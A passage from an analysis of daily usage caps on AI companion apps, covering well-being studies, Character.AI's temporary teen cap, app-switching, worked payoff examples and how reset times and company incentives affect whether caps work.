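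Other outcomes look less promising. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined studies in which people temporarily gave up social media completely, and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. This is compatible with the earlier review's result, since the two reviews measured different outcomes and this one covered only complete abstinence. A cap that allows two hours a day is closer to the trials in which people cut down than to those in which they quit.

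Heavy users may also benefit more from a cap. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem* recruited only people who used social media for at least two hours a day, because earlier work had found changes mainly in heavy users. If the same holds for companion apps, a fairly generous cap would affect the people with the most to gain. It would also affect the widow with her three planned hours, who would count as a heavy user in such a trial.

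These trials test whether using less is good for people, not whether a cap can make them use less. Participants agreed to cut down and could drop out. The samples are at least mostly adult. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 articles, all of which studied college students or other adults. The British government commissioned pilots in which some 13- to 17-year-olds had a limit of 15 minutes a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) reports on these pilots through qualitative research, which can describe what such a limit is like but can't measure its average effect.

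According to Gao's summary, a 2008 study of an online gambling site by Anja Broda and colleagues found that most users stayed within limits they had set for themselves. Those who exceeded their limits bet rationally and did not do badly as a result. This doesn't quite fit the cue-triggered model, in which going over a limit should be a sign of trouble. But people who set their own limits may set them so high that they rarely reach them. The study's title also refers to deposit limits, which restrict the money a gambler pays in. A gambler who runs out of money can't replace it by switching sites, whereas a companion user who runs out of minutes can often continue elsewhere for free.

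### Character.AI's four weeks

One large companion app has used a daily cap, but for less than four weeks. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit to zero (Çelebi, 2025, *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users*).

There appear to be no public figures on how much time users spent chatting during those weeks. Even the company's logs would be hard to interpret. The teenagers knew that their chats were about to end, and Gao's "last hurrah" effect suggests that some would have used every minute they had left. Also, if the software worked, no user could exceed the cap on Character.AI, so a fall in time spent there would prove little. The useful measure would be total time on all chatbots, which no single company can see.

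The company could have learned more by starting the cap on different dates for two randomly chosen groups. It could then have asked both groups each day how long they had spent on other apps, how they had slept, and whether they were glad the chat had stopped.

The cap also depended on knowing who was under 18. Character.AI said it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how well the checks would work. A cap for everyone would avoid that problem but cover many adults who don't need one.

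Neowin also describes new features for making videos, stories and streams with characters, which the company planned "to keep teens engaged". These features may be healthier than long private chats, but they show how a company can respond to a limit on one activity by offering others that the limit doesn't cover. A legal cap that measured only "chatting time" would also miss the time users spend on those other activities.

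### When users go elsewhere

Companion app users do switch apps when they lose access. After Doubao and Qwen withdrew their user-built personas in 2026, the companies behind other Chinese chatbots reported an influx of users. But those users had lost their companions permanently, and someone who reaches a daily cap has less reason to switch because they can return the next morning.

Users could also get around a cap by opening a second account, and a company may fail to stop them even when it has strong reasons to keep them out. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI discovered that the attacker, whose account it had banned eight months earlier, had opened another, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). This is one extreme case, and it doesn't show how often ordinary users would open a second account to get an extra hour.

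Gao's worked example can show how much switching would matter. In it, a person would talk for five hours on a triggered day, so a three-hour cap blocks two. Suppose the person spends some share of those two hours on another chatbot, where an hour has the same value and does the same harm as on the capped app.

| Share of blocked time moved to another app | Total chat on a triggered day | Payoff that day |
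|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 18 |
| A quarter | 3½ hours | 14 |
| Half | 4 hours | 8 |
| All | 5 hours | −10 |

Without the three-hour cap, the payoff is also −10. A person who moves half of the blocked time elsewhere still gets about 64 percent of the cap's benefit, because the fifth hour of a session does far more damage than the fourth. A cap can therefore be worth having even if people get around much of it.

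If users shift all of the blocked time elsewhere, the theorem still holds but has no practical use. Gao suggests a version of the model in which a triggered person has their own level of use, which may exceed the cap. If that level doesn't depend on the cap, tightening the cap has no effect on welfare.

The theorem fails if the other app is more harmful. If all four blocked half-hours move to an app with weaker safeguards, and each does 2 more units of harm there, the payoff falls to −18 and the person would have been better off without the cap. This is the most serious form of the objection, because small companies may offer the easiest way around a cap and also be the least careful about what their chatbots say.

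Switching also reduces the harm that a cap does. Under a two-hour cap, the widow could spend her third hour with a different chatbot. That hour would be worth less to her because the chatbot would have no history with her, but it would still have some value. The cap's net effect depends on who switches more. If people in a triggered state switch at once while people with planned conversations obey the rule, the cap harms the second group without helping the first.

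Users who reach a cap on a companion app might not switch to another app, because companions are harder to replace than games. Someone who misses a particular companion may not want to explain himself to a new one late at night, though someone who is bored or lonely might accept any chatbot, or a video. A rule that covered general-purpose chatbots and counted time across all of them would prevent more switching, but companies would have to share data on who was talking to a chatbot and for how long. Many users might reasonably object to that more than to the cap.

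### A day with more than one trigger

In Gao's model, a day's use is either triggered or deliberate. A real day has room for both.

Consider a woman who wants to talk to her companion for an hour each evening and not at all in the morning. On some mornings, a cue sets off a session that lasts until she has to leave for work two hours later, unless something stops it sooner. Suppose that each half-hour of morning chat leaves her 1 unit worse off overall, because she skips breakfast and arrives late. An evening chat of $e$ half-hours is worth

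$$4e-e^2,$$

which peaks at 4 units for one hour. The table shows a day with a morning trigger under four rules. The numbers are invented and leave out later harm.

| Rule | Morning | Evening | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour cap | 2 hours (−4) | 1 hour (+4) | 0 |
| Two-hour cap | 2 hours (−4) | None | −4 |
| One-hour cap | 1 hour (−2) | None | −2 |
| Two-hour cap with a one-hour session limit | 1 hour (−2) | 1 hour (+4) | 2 |

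On a day without a trigger, she talks for an hour in the evening and gets 4 units under every rule. On each triggered day, she does 4 units worse under a two-hour cap than under a three-hour cap. Applying the theorem to her daily total would wrongly predict that the two-hour cap is at least as good for her, because her best daily amount is one hour.

The theorem doesn't cover her because it requires each period to have its own cap, whatever the person did earlier. If the morning and evening are separate periods and she uses $m$ in the morning, a daily cap of $Q$ leaves her an evening cap of

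$$Q-m.$$

The proof works only if the amount she would deliberately choose always fits under the tighter cap. That condition fails after a two-hour morning, because the tighter cap leaves her no time for the evening. Separate one-hour caps for the morning and the evening would meet it. A one-hour session limit has nearly the same effect for her, since she has one session in the morning and one in the evening.

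The lost hour doesn't always make a tighter cap worse. If her morning sessions always ran until the cap stopped them, she would have no time left for the evening under any cap, and a two-hour cap would be better than a three-hour one because it would end the morning session sooner. The two-hour cap is worse when a lapse would have ended by itself after two hours but before three, because only the three-hour cap would then leave her time for the evening.

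Losing the hour also matters less if she can have the same conversation the next day, and it might even help her if her evening sessions were usually lapses too. It matters most if she had planned something for that evening that can't wait, such as preparing for a hospital appointment in the morning.

If a cue triggers her one morning in three, adding the session limit to the two-hour cap raises her average from 1.3 units a day to 3.3. But the session limit won't help if she can open a new conversation after a minute's pause, because when triggered she will still use up both hours before work. Adam's Law combines the same two limits for children but doesn't specify how long the pause must be. It would have to outlast the triggered state, and nobody has measured how long that state lasts in users of companion apps.

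Session limits have their own drawback, since they would break up the widow's three-hour evening. A gentler design would let people reserve time in advance. The woman could set aside an hour for after six o'clock, and a lapse in the morning couldn't use it up. Any change to that reservation would take effect the next day.

### How companies might respond

A cap might pay for itself by attracting cautious customers, as Gao suggests. His example is a casino that limits how much a gambler can bet at a table, although he notes that people usually explain these limits as a way to protect the casino from risk.

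A cap's effect on a company's profits depends on how its companion app earns money. Suppose the heaviest 5 percent of users account for 30 percent of an app's hours, and a cap halves their time. A company that sells advertising by the hour would lose 15 percent of its income and need about 20 percent more ordinary users to make up for it. A company that charges a flat subscription would lose only the fees of users who cancel. If a third of the heaviest users left, it would need less than 2 percent more subscribers to replace them, and it would save on computing costs.

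These figures are invented, but they suggest that subscription companies have little to lose from a cap. Few have tried one for adults, which may mean that heavy users are more profitable than a flat fee implies, for instance because they buy extras. Character.AI's cap doesn't test this idea because the company introduced it as a step toward ending the chats, while facing lawsuits from families. The Assembly committee lists Meta's daily time limits for its AI characters among companies' safety measures, but those limits are a parental control for teenagers.

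A company that sets its own cap could also sell exemptions from it. A person in a triggered state would pay and keep using the app, so the cap would work like the taxes that Bernheim and Rangel warn against. A legal cap with no paid exemptions avoids this problem.

A legal cap would give companies a reason to earn more from each permitted hour. They could show more advertisements, offer more virtual gifts, or send a message when the day's allowance is about to expire unused. A countdown of the minutes left helps people plan, but it could also make the time feel scarce and encourage them to use all of it. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, however, a cap leads companies to make their apps less addictive. The evidence from gaming can't settle the question. Revenue from games for ages 9 and over fell after China's 2021 rule, so companies didn't recover all their losses through extra sales, but the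 rule also restricted how they could promote games to minors.

A limit can create cues even if the company does nothing. Wang reports in a working paper that China's fixed hour of play, from 8 to 9 p.m., seems to have led young players to play in groups, since everyone knew when their friends would be online. The time when a companion app's allowance resets could become a cue in the same way.

The reset time can also determine whether a cap works. If the count restarts at midnight, a man who talks from 11 p.m. to 1:30 a.m. uses one hour of Tuesday's allowance and an hour and a half of Wednesday's, so a two-hour cap doesn't interrupt him. On Wednesday night he has half an hour left. The app stops at 11:30, but he gets two more hours if he stays awake until midnight. If the count restarts at 5 a.m., the cap stops him at 1 a.m. on the first night, and he would have to stay awake another four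 hours to get more time.
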